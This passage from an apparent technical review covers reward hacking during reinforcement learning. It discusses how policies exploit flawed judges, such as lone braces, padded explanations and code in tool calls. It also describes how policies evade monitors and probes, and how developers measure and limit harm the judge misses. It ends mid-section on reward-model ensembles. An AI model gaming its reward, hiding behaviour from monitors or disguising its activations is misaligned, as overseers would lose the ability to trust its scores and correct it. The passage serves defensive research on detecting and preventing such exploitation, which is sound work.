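In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, every exploit occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts before the experiment. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in difficulty. In seven of them, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems alone, and it never did so on the easy problems alone. (The two sets also drew on different sources, but the difference in rewards described below persisted within a single source.)

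GRPO's comparison within groups explains most of this. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and a share q of the group earns 1. The mean is then q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so a rewarded response has the advantage

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q) / q)

If a cheat earns the only reward in a group of eight, its advantage is about 2.6. If seven of the eight earn a reward, each of the seven has an advantage of about 0.4. (The study's software calculates the standard deviation slightly differently, which lowers both figures by about 6%.) Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted cheat had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the ratio would still have been about two, because subtracting the group's mean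 already gives a rare success a larger advantage.

Rejected cheats matter too, because each one gets a negative advantage. If the judge accepts a cheat with probability f, the average advantage of trying it is

(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

Training therefore reinforces a cheat on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the group's responses overall. Multiplying this difference by the cheat's starting frequency raised the AUROC to 0.993, though this was a secondary analysis.

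The correction can reverse the ranking of A and B in the earlier example. If rewards are 0 or 1, B still ranks first when fewer than 20% of rollouts receive a 1, and A ranks first when more than 20% do. Above 30%, training suppresses B because the judge passes B less often than it passes an average rollout. An audit should therefore also record how often ordinary rollouts receive the reward.

For an agent, the hard tasks are the ones it can rarely complete safely. On such a task, a harmful shortcut that the judge misses may be the only rollout in its group that earns the full reward, like the erased backups in the laptop example. It makes sense to calculate exposure separately for these tasks, because an average over all tasks could hide dangerously high exposure on the hard ones. The experiment did not test this on agents.

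### Masking a known exploit

The researchers also repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern wherever it appeared. In two runs, the rule rejected the pattern with the highest false-positive rate. The policy had not exploited that pattern first in the original runs, and its first exploit stayed the same. In the other two runs, the rule rejected the pattern the policy had originally exploited first. The policy then exploited a different pattern, only 10 and 20 steps later than its first exploit in the original runs.

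Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate alone did not predict it in any. In the fourth run, the pattern with the highest exposure had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge was already accepting 26% of all responses, so the pattern gave almost no advantage and never spread.

Masking the worst exploit is therefore not enough if the next one is nearly as exposed, and the developer has to recalculate and continue down the list. The masking rule must also recognize the behaviour itself, not just a surface feature such as the tool-call tag in Sha and colleagues' first rule.

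Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern took hold later, always with a higher false-positive rate than the first. As the first exploit fills the groups, the average acceptance rate approaches that exploit's rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often still has an advantage. Three of these second patterns had started with exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, below the level at which any pattern in the main runs became an exploit.

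In the earlier example, an agent that had settled on B would gain by switching to A, if it still sometimes tried A. A high miss rate therefore matters even when the starting frequency is low, especially in a long training run.

### Why average accuracy is a poor test

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a labelled test set. Suppose the set has 1,000 rollouts, including 20 in which the agent erases backups. A judge that passes all 20 but classifies the other 980 correctly is 98% accurate. If the starting policy also erases backups in 2% of rollouts, this judge's exposure is 5.1 wrongly rewarded rollouts per 256-rollout step. A judge that misses 10% of these rollouts would have an exposure of about 0.5, even if its other mistakes lowered its overall accuracy to 90%.

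Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found this problem in mathematics. They fine-tuned a small model to check answers, which made it more accurate on a fixed test set. They then used the original and fine-tuned models as judges in separate reinforcement learning runs, each applied after a rule-based checker. The policy trained with the fine-tuned judge learned to fool it, and its best average benchmark score was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original model.

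*Which Loopholes Get Found?* used the same two judges and offers an explanation. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, while the original accepted one on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one, even though the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on average (97.9% against 93.3%).

A judge with a lower average false-positive rate can still be worse to train against. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted wrong answers within a set distance above or below the correct one. When they restricted the errors to one side, the checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to systematically over- or underestimate.

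Accuracy is still useful for ruling judges out. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites one in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was before training, while those with 92% or more improved it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) similarly concludes that accuracy on its benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training. The choice of test outputs also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training a reward model scores only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on other models' outputs may be a poor guide to its accuracy in training.

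A more informative check is to give the judge two outputs, one better than the other, and see which it prefers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) applied this check to a task somewhat closer to agent safety. The policy had to explain why a permission system had allowed or blocked a tool call, and a program could work out exactly which facts had determined the decision. One faulty judge checked only whether the cited facts were enough to determine the decision, so it couldn't penalize irrelevant ones. Before training, it preferred the worse explanation in 20.8% of pairs.

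As expected, the policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts when only three were decisive. The judge's average score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. This judge did worse than an exact one in every replication run, but the amount of damage varied, and the advance test did not reliably predict it. To adapt the test to a risk judge, a developer could pair a safe and a harmful rollout of the same task and look for kinds of harm that the judge rates better than safe work.

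### How deeply a policy can fool different judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, asked how far exploitation goes once it starts. Wang trained two Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using 12 policy–judge pairs. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer, so they were more like a risk judge than the judges described so far.

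Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a correct answer from the starting policy above a wrong one. The depth of exploitation was how far the false-positive rate rose from its starting level towards 100%, averaged over steps 101 to 150. The table shows the seven pairs with the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
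|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Judges with a higher AUC generally performed better under training. Across all 12 pairs, the rank correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Size alone was a poor predictor, as the results for the three largest judges show. By the end, even the best judge in the table accepted nearly half of all wrong answers.

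This is compatible with the results on average accuracy. Wang used general-purpose models as judges without fine-tuning them and measured their AUC on the policy's own answers, whereas the judge that failed for Huang and colleagues had become more accurate through fine-tuning. AUC is probably a reasonable way to compare untuned judges, but it doesn't show which errors a policy will exploit.

None of the 12 pairs gained more than four percentage points in average accuracy on unseen problems. To test whether the judges were the cause, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger policy then improved by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges explain its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), and it may have been unable to learn much in so short a run. But its accuracy stayed at about 32% with correct rewards and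 fell to between 2% and 11% with the three weakest judges, so those judges did make it worse.

The experiment was less conclusive about the capability gap between judge and policy. The 0.5-billion policy reached the halfway mark against the 3-billion Qwen judge about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5-billion policy did against the 7-billion one, although it should have taken longer if a larger gap protects the judge. A second comparison, also chosen in advance, contradicted the same prediction. But Wang's measure of the gap is the judge's AUC (on a logarithmic scale) minus a constant for each policy, so the gap and the AUC are closely related, and 12 pairs were too few to separate their effects.

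Only one judge in the study was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about agents that are much more capable than their judges, where the gap would be most worrying.

### Behaviours missing from the list

The wrong answers that fooled Wang's judges were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake in them. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. An audit for lone braces and other known tricks would have missed these errors. The equivalent in an agent might be a sensible-looking rollout with one wrong recipient or one misread permission. Such errors are hard to include in an audit checklist except as "subtle mistakes".

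*Gaia2* reports a different problem, which arose when its judge was used to train an agent. On search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into the tool calls that write data, and this tricked the judge into accepting wrong results. Adding a general style check solved the problem. Because the code grew more complex during training, the starting policy may never have produced the final version, in which case a test on that policy's outputs would have measured zero exposure to it.

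Automatically generated test cases can extend the list, but they have the same limit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses such cases to search for errors in reward programs before training, and warns that finding zero false positives among them does not rule out false positives on other outputs a policy might write.

A developer can at least estimate how much the list leaves out by having people read rollouts from the starting policy. In the example with A and B, the two exposures add up to 3.3 wrongly rewarded rollouts per step, or 1.3% of all rollouts. If the list is complete, people who read 1,000 rollouts should find about 13 harmful ones that the judge passed. If they find 25, about half of the harm the judge missed comes from behaviours that nobody listed. This check covers only harmful behaviour that the starting policy already shows and that the readers can recognize.

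The miss rates may also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers that a judge correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% when stronger models wrote the answers. The study compared different models rather than one model improving through training, and the survey found no training studies of judges for agents. But if an agent's harmful rollouts also become harder to recognize during training, the miss rates measured beforehand will be too low.

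## Measuring during training whether harm shrinks or moves

Tests run before training cover only the starting policy, and the agent moves away from that policy as it trains. To find out whether harm is shrinking or shifting into forms the judge misses, a developer has to keep measuring harm during training with something other than the judge.

### Why the judge's own score hides its misses

In the laptop example, the judge's count of harmful rollouts could fall to zero while true harm rose. The judge returns "safe" both for careful work and for the harm it misses, so no statistic based on its verdicts alone can distinguish the two.

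In Wang's arithmetic runs with Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate on held-out problems rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps, even though its accuracy fell. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found the same problem in systems that save money by using a cheap model's answer whenever a verifier accepts it. The error rate computed through the verifier stayed at 3%, while the true error rate reached 32%.

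Accurate labels can also mislead if they come only from training rollouts. In the same runs with the 3-billion judge, the policy's true accuracy on its training problems rose from 24% to 39% before falling again. Wang tested the step-50 policy on held-out problems and found that its accuracy had risen by 13 points when it sampled words at random, as in training, but had changed by only 0.4 points when it always chose the most likely next word. The policy was giving its usual answer more consistently and had not become better at arithmetic. Harm could appear to fall in the same way, so it is safer to measure it on held-out tasks, with the sampling settings the agent will use once deployed.

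### What a reference judge can and can't do

A reference judge scores rollouts for measurement only. Its score never enters the reward, so training does not directly reward the policy for exploiting the judge's errors. A rollout counts as missed harm if the reference judge rates it harmful and the training judge rates it acceptable.

Lee and colleagues used two references. The primary one, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, scored all 76,800 responses in each run. It labels responses safe, controversial or unsafe, and they counted only "unsafe" as harmful. The other, gpt-oss-120b, is a much larger general-purpose model that scored every response to a harmful prompt and a fifth of the rest.

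A reference judge makes mistakes too. Let m be the true rate of missed harm, s the fraction of it that the reference recognizes, q the rate of safe responses that the training judge passes, and a the fraction of those that the reference wrongly calls harmful. Then

measured rate = s·m + a·q

With m = 1%, s = 50%, q = 95% and a = 1%, the measured rate is 1.45%, and about two thirds of it is false alarms. Human labels suggest that false alarms were also common in the Jev study, so its figures are better evidence of whether missed harm rose or fell than of how much there was.

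The other danger is that s falls during training. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a model on programming problems and penalized it whenever a judge suspected cheating. In the three runs they checked, that judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%, so much of what fooled the first judge also fooled them. A reference can therefore miss more harm as the training judge does, and a fall in missed harm is more convincing if two dissimilar references both show it.

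### Share and amount of missed harm

Lee and colleagues calculate two percentages from the same count. Both use only the responses to harmful prompts.

share of missed harm = missed harmful responses / all harmful responses

amount of missed harm = missed harmful responses / all responses

(Their names for these are the gate-pass rate and the passed-harm rate.) It follows that

amount = total harm rate × share

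so the amount rises only if the share grows by a larger factor than total harm shrinks. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 responses in each row:

| | Harmful responses | Missed by the judge | Share of missed harm | Amount of missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 100 | 15 | 15% | 1.5% |
| Late, with concentration | 30 | 6 | 20% | 0.6% |
| Late, with escape | 60 | 24 | 40% | 2.4% |

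The share has risen and total harm has fallen in both late rows, so only the amount of missed harm separates them.

### How the Jev study worked

Jev is a commercial judge that answers a fixed question with a probability and no text. Here the question was whether a response contained content that meaningfully helps cause harm. If the probability is p, Jev's confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p.

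A confidence gate then determines which verdicts to trust. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples. Responses with p between 0.07 and 0.93 count as uncertain, and some set-ups send them to a stronger judge. A harmful response with p below 0.07 is accepted without further checks, and the study counts only these confident errors as missed harm.

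Before training, Lee and colleagues tested Jev on responses that people had labelled. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all its confident errors would reward harm. They also added sentences to 801 harmful responses, such as a claim that the content was safe. This flipped at most 1.7% of Jev's verdicts and none of the confident ones, so Jev was largely resistant to crude reassurance.

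They then trained two chat models without tools, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 300 steps of GRPO. Each step used 32 prompts with eight responses to each. About 40% of the prompts were harmful. The others were borderline or ordinary, and on those the policy earned reward for not refusing. The conditions differed mainly in the reward for harmful prompts:

- **Probability:** the reward was 1 − p, so a response that Jev considered 4% likely to be harmful earned 0.96. A variant added a helpfulness score on the other prompts.
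- **Binary:** the reward was 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- **WildGuard:** the formula was again 1 − p, but the probability came from WildGuard, an open safety classifier.
- **GPT-4o-mini:** this model gave yes-or-no verdicts, on every response in one condition and only on those Jev was unsure about in another.

Of the 23 runs, 11 used Jev's probability as the reward throughout. The binary and WildGuard conditions ran only on Llama, with two random seeds each.

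To see how missed harm changed, Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. The early window contains about 5,100 responses to about 640 harmful prompts, eight per prompt, and responses to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Treating them as independent would make the result look too certain, so they used a bootstrap that kept each prompt's responses together. They drew prompts at random with replacement, recalculated the rate and repeated this 2,000 times for each window. They counted a change as significant if its 95% interval excluded zero.

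### Jev's probability as the reward

As measured by Qwen3Guard, the amount of missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was significant in seven. As measured by gpt-oss, it fell in ten of the 11. The share of harm that was missed rose in nine of the 11 runs under Qwen3Guard, so the usual pattern was concentration.

The table gives early and late percentages for six of the Llama runs. Qwen3Guard measured total harm and the share.

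| Reward and seed | Total harm | Share of missed harm | Amount of missed harm, Qwen3Guard | Amount of missed harm, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev probability, 42 | 10.3 → 3.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
| Jev probability, 43 | 13.9 → 4.0 | 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Jev binary, 42 | 17.1 → 16.5 | 14.1 → 23.9 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 |
| Jev binary, 43 | 19.5 → 12.4 | 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
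| WildGuard probability, 42 | 8.8 → 0.4 | 3.1 → 55.2 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| WildGuard probability, 43 | 10.1 → 0.6 | 1.5 → 33.0 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

In the first run, total harm fell by about 70% and the missed share rose by about a quarter, so much less harm was missed than before. The second run differed only in its seed. Total harm fell by the same proportion, but the missed share more than doubled, which cancelled most of the improvement.

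These measurements come from randomly sampled training responses, so Wang's caution about consistency applies here. More consistent refusals can't be the whole explanation, though. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the policies answered without random sampling, and the rate of successful attacks on Llama fell from 28.7% to 4.0% and 15.3% in the two seeds. Their likeliest answers had therefore become safer as well. (HarmBench counts all harm, so it can't show what happened to missed harm in particular.)

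Along with the safety gains, Qwen's refusals on a test of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose from 17.9% to 47.8% and 76.9%, but Llama's fell.

### Rounding the same judge to 0 or 1

With the binary reward, missed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points under Qwen3Guard, and both increases were significant. Missed harm also rose in both runs under gpt-oss. Yet the HarmBench attack rate ended at 16.3% and 16.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original model, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have accepted both policies.

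These figures may understate the missed harm. The binary reward gives full marks to any harmful response with p below 0.5, but the study counts a response as missed only if p is at most 0.07. Harmful responses between those limits earned as much as a refusal but are not counted as missed.

Lee and colleagues point to the training signal that binary rewards produce. With the binary reward on Llama, 92% of the harmful-prompt groups had eight equal rewards and so gave the policy no training signal, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward was the probability. Early in training, in the groups whose rewards differed, the standard deviation of the rewards was about 0.41 with the binary reward and 0.06 with the probability. With the binary reward, the policy therefore learned from only a few groups, in which the rewards differed widely.

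A small example shows why sparseness could matter. Suppose seven of eight responses are refusals with p = 0.01, and the eighth is harmful but Jev gives it only 0.05. With the probability reward, the refusals earn 0.99 and the harmful response earns 0.95. The group's standard deviation is about 0.013, so the harmful response gets an advantage of about −2.6 and the update suppresses it. With the binary reward, all eight earn 1, so every advantage is zero. If the group also contained a response that Jev flags, the binary reward would reinforce the missed harm as strongly as the refusals.

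The size of the signal is a less convincing cause, because Lee and colleagues used GRPO's usual group normalization. Dividing by the standard deviation gives groups advantages of similar size whether their rewards vary a little or a lot. They also didn't vary sparseness separately from the form of the reward, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Yes-or-no rewards didn't have the same effect everywhere either. When GPT-4o-mini judged every response to a harmful prompt, missed harm rose in both Llama runs and fell in both Qwen runs, but none of the four changes was significant. Lee and colleagues didn't try yes-or-no Jev rewards on Qwen, so the escape could be specific to one model.

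It could also be specific to one kind of harm. A later breakdown of the binary runs showed rises of 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, which made up about a tenth of the harmful prompts. The rises on the other harmful prompts were 1.1 and 1.2 points and not significant. This pattern appeared only with Qwen3Guard, as gpt-oss showed no significant change on the health prompts. It is still a reason to calculate missed harm for each kind of behaviour as well as overall.

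### When the reference judges disagree

The WildGuard runs look the best in the table on total harm under Qwen3Guard, which fell below 1%. Missed harm was flat under Qwen3Guard but rose in both runs under gpt-oss. In one run it more than doubled, from 0.95% to 2.01%, which was a significant increase.

Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. Qwen3Guard classified only 18 of 310 such late responses as unsafe. Both WildGuard policies scored worse than the original model on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark of harmful requests (0.046 and 0.031 against 0.018, where lower is safer), which gives some support to gpt-oss's judgments. No person checked these responses, so the escape is likely but not established.

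Lee and colleagues would have seen no sign of it if they had used only Qwen3Guard. Jev and WildGuard both supplied probabilities, but only the WildGuard runs produced this warning, so the results don't show that a probability reward is safe with every judge.

### Using the score as a penalty or a filter

In the Jev study, the judge's score was the whole reward on harmful prompts. A developer can also keep a separate reward for completing the task and use the judge as a monitor, which steps in when it suspects bad behaviour. Wong and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

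- subtract a penalty proportional to the monitor's score
- subtract a fixed penalty when the score passes a threshold
- drop the flagged rollouts from the update, so that they are neither rewarded nor punished (they call this screening)

The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that tested its code. Each set-up had ten runs of 400 steps. The two monitors were a language-model judge and a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations instead of its text.

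A fixed penalty from either monitor did little, and most runs still learned to cheat. The judge had been 86% accurate on a test set, but simulated monitors that were right only 70% of the time and made their mistakes at random worked at least as well. The policy could not exploit random mistakes, as the noise calculation by Gao and colleagues would suggest, whereas the real judge had recognizable weaknesses. For instance, 29% of cheating solutions came with a section explaining the code when the judge was used, compared with 5% without a monitor, and the judge was slightly less accurate on solutions with such a section.

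No single method was best throughout. Heavier penalties and lower thresholds suppressed more cheating but gave the policy a stronger incentive to evade the monitor. With the heaviest proportional penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided being flagged. Screening with a probe stopped the policy from learning to disguise its activations, though it could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start. Screening with the judge did not help.

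Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful cheat, but the update still reinforced some correct solutions that also replaced the test function, so that behavior became more common. An equivalent filter for an agent would drop rollouts in which a backup disappears but keep those in which the agent changed the backup settings and happened to do no damage.

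Wong and colleagues found that four changes mostly held up on new tasks: a lower threshold for intervening, a more capable judge, screening when the monitor is a probe, and easier training problems. In a medical chat task, where the policy had learned to agree with patients' mistaken guesses, the improved monitors reduced this behaviour to the level of a model trained without the incentive. In a biography task, where the policy invented facts, the improved judge reduced the behaviour by 86 points, but the improved probe reduced it by only 9. The result on easier problems fits with *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, where every exploit occurred on hard problems. All of this comes from one small model and from loopholes that the researchers already knew how to label.

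Graded scores prevented escape in the Jev study but encouraged evasion in the programming study, which may be because the policies had different ways to earn reward. On the Jev study's harmful prompts, the policy could always refuse and score well. In the programming task, a proportional penalty lowered the reward for almost every answer, including honest attempts, until avoiding the monitor mattered more than solving the problem. The programming result may be the closer guide for agents, because their risk judge is usually combined with a reward for completing the task, as in AgentSafeEvo. A developer who replaces a yes-or-no safety label with a probability should therefore test the change rather than assume that the Jev result will carry over.

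### Measuring missed harm in tool-using agents

No published study seems to have tracked the harm a judge misses while a tool-using agent trains. Wang and colleagues came fairly close in AgentSafeEvo, where they saved defenders from several stages of training and tested each on tasks generated from the same 100 held-out seeds. The strongest attacker succeeded 92.6% of the time against the untrained defender and 49.8% of the time against the final one. They didn't report how many of the remaining successes the training judge would have passed, so we can't tell whether harm only shrank or some of it moved to behavior the judge misses.

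Measuring missed harm is difficult partly because the risk judge's verdicts must be checked against some reference. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which also trains agents with GRPO and automated evaluators, points out that agent safety often lacks objective labels. Agents' actions can be logged, however. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, counts the episodes in which the environment logged a predefined unsafe tool call and separately collects a language model's verdict on each episode. During training, a developer could compare such a log with the risk judge's verdicts and, without using a second model, count every rollout that the judge passed despite a logged unsafe call as missed harm.

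Such a log would miss the lost backups in the laptop example, because the agent used an ordinary settings tool. Checking how many days the tool keeps old copies would have caught the loss. Using both kinds of reference therefore makes sense, with programs for harms that leave a clear trace and models for the others.

The denominator also has to change to all rollouts of tasks where harm is possible, because agents can do harm on innocent requests. Those tasks should stay the same across checkpoints. In AgentSafeEvo, the attacker keeps writing harder tasks, so missed harm in the training rollouts could rise even if the defender were improving.

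The measurement also needs many rollouts. Suppose a developer runs 500 fixed tasks eight times each and finds missed harm in 1.5% of the 4,000 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.4 points. If repeated attempts at one task have a correlation of 0.3, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 7 × 0.3) ≈ 1.8, to about 0.7 points. A fall from 1.5% to 0.75% would then narrowly miss significance if the developer treated the two measurements as separate samples. Comparing each task with itself across checkpoints removes some of this noise, and adding tasks helps more than adding attempts at the same ones.

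### When to continue, stop or roll back

Lee and colleagues propose a decision rule based on the amount of missed harm. They derived the rule from their results, so it still needs to be tested on new runs. The table extends it slightly to cover rolling back to a saved checkpoint, which is not part of their protocol for evaluating completed runs.

| Change in missed harm since early training | Decision |
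|---|---|
| Significant fall under the primary reference and no significant rise under the second | Continue, even if the share has risen |
| No significant change under the primary reference, or a significant rise only under the second | Pause, and have people read rollouts that the judge passed |
| Significant rise under the primary reference | Stop, roll back, and change the judge or the reward before resuming |

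An unclear result does not count as a pass. Four of the 11 Jev probability runs had unclear results, even though missed harm fell in all four.

The rule depends only on the direction of change, so a run that started with a lot of missed harm could pass and still be dangerous. A developer should therefore also set an absolute limit on missed harm beforehand. This limit should be far lower for actions that can't be undone, such as payments or deletions, than for a clumsy email. The developer should also track refusals and completed tasks, since an agent that does nothing will have no missed harm.

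Frequent checks produce some false alarms. If nothing has changed, each comparison has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant rise, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a run with six checks could be as high as 15%. Pausing after a single warning does little harm, but it is reasonable to measure again on fresh rollouts before discarding days of training.

Comparing only an early and a late window can miss a temporary failure. In one of the Llama runs with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, the HarmBench attack rate was 73.0% at step 100 and 1.7% at step 200. Most of that failure fell between Lee and colleagues' two windows. In one of the Jev probability runs, the rate was 3.3% at step 100, 1.3% at step 200 and 15.3% at step 300, so the final checkpoint was the worst of the three. It helps to save checkpoints often, measure each one and roll back to the best, which may not be the most recent.

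If the developer resumes from an earlier checkpoint with the same judge and reward, the agent has the same incentive that caused the problem. If the judge outputs probabilities and the developer has been rounding them, using the unrounded probabilities is the easiest change to try. But if the judge is confidently wrong about a whole kind of harm, even the unrounded probabilities contain little useful information about it, and the developer has to change the judge.

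A probe that monitors the policy's activations should also be rerun on a fixed set of bad examples at every checkpoint, to check that it still recognizes them. In one of Wong and colleagues' runs, the policy never started cheating and everything looked normal from the outside, but the proportion of known cheating examples that the probe recognized fell from 89% to 48%. The policy's activations had shifted during training, so the probe would probably have missed much of any cheating that began later.

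## Using several judges at once

A developer who finds that missed harm is growing has to change the judge, and one option is to add more judges. Extra judges help only against harm that at least one of them recognizes, so they help less when they often make the same mistakes.

### Ways to combine the scores

Several judges can each rate the safety of a rollout from 0 to 1, giving scores r₁, r₂ and so on. In the laptop example, three judges might give careful work 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. They might give the rollout that erases the backups 0.98, 0.97 and 0.10, because only the third judge recognizes the harm. The table shows the reward each rule would produce.

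| Rule | Reward | Careful work | Erased backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | mean of all rᵢ | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Worst case | lowest rᵢ | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | mean − λ · variance, here with λ = 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Majority vote | 1 if most rᵢ are at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any-judge veto | 1 if every rᵢ is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Delegation | r₁ if it is above 0.93 or below 0.07, otherwise r₃ | 0.80 | 0.98 |

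The average ranks careful work first, but only by 0.17. If erasing the backups earns an extra 0.4 for finishing the task, as the shortcuts did in the three-behaviour example, the agent still gains by erasing them. The disagreement penalty widens the gap to 0.25, which is still too small, and λ would have to be about 1.4 to raise it to 0.4. Only the worst-case rule and the veto make the third judge's low score decisive. Delegation does badly here because the first judge is confident but wrong, so the rollout never reaches the third judge.

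The rules that miss the least harm also raise the most false alarms. Under a veto or the worst-case rule, a single overcautious judge can lower the reward for safe work. A majority vote prevents this, but it also overrules a single judge that correctly detects harm the others miss. The disagreement penalty lowers the reward for anything the judges disagree on, including safe work that just looks unusual.

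The scores also need a common scale. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only which of two answers to the same prompt is better, so all its scores for that prompt could be shifted by any constant without changing the comparisons. The lowest score may then come from whichever model has the lowest constant. Judges that return probabilities avoid this problem, but if one is much harsher than the rest, the worst-case rule amounts to using that judge alone.

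### Independent and shared errors

If two judges each miss 10% of harmful rollouts and their errors are independent, 10% × 10% = 1% of harmful rollouts get past both. If the second judge also misses half of the rollouts that the first one misses, 5% get past both. Each judge's own miss rate is 10% in both cases, so a developer who measured only those rates could assume independence and underestimate the remaining harm by a factor of five.

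With three judges that each miss 10% of harm and wrongly flag 5% of safe rollouts, independence would give these figures:

| Rule | Harm missed | Safe rollouts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 5% |
| Majority vote of three | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Any-judge veto of three | 0.1% | 14.3% |

The 14.3% is 1 − 0.95³, the chance that at least one of three independent judges raises a false alarm. If the judges share errors, the veto raises fewer false alarms but misses more harm. With three identical judges, the veto has the same rates as a single judge, 5% for false alarms and 10% for missed harm.

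Training makes the shared misses matter more than these averages suggest. Suppose that, in the three-behaviour example, a second judge with a veto catches half of the missed shortcuts and never flags careful work. By the exponential formula, the frequency of missed shortcuts then falls from 26.8% to 15.4% for β = 0.2, and from 73.2% to 57.7% for β = 0.1. The second judge halves the starting frequency of missed shortcuts, but a shortcut that both judges miss gets the same reward as before, so an extra judge can delay overoptimization without preventing it.

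### Early results with reward-model ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested several of these rules in a smaller version of the experiment by Gao and colleagues. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold judge and labelled the data for the proxies, most of which had 44 million parameters. The five proxies in each ensemble shared the same training data and pretrained starting model, and differed only in their random seeds, which changed the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

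They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter chat policy with best-of-n sampling, choosing from up to 12,500 answers, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO. In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were higher than those of single proxies, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case rule and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

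Under PPO, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing final quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 for the same effect, which considerably limited the policy's improvement.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference data. They trained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each language model, again with different seeds. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model with ensembles whose members did not.

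All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out preferences, but they disagreed once a policy had been optimized. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. For the largest models on a summarization task, best-of-n sampling produced these results, as scored by a larger reward model:

| Reward used to pick the summary | Preferred to the unoptimized policy's summary |
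|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Average of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Average of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

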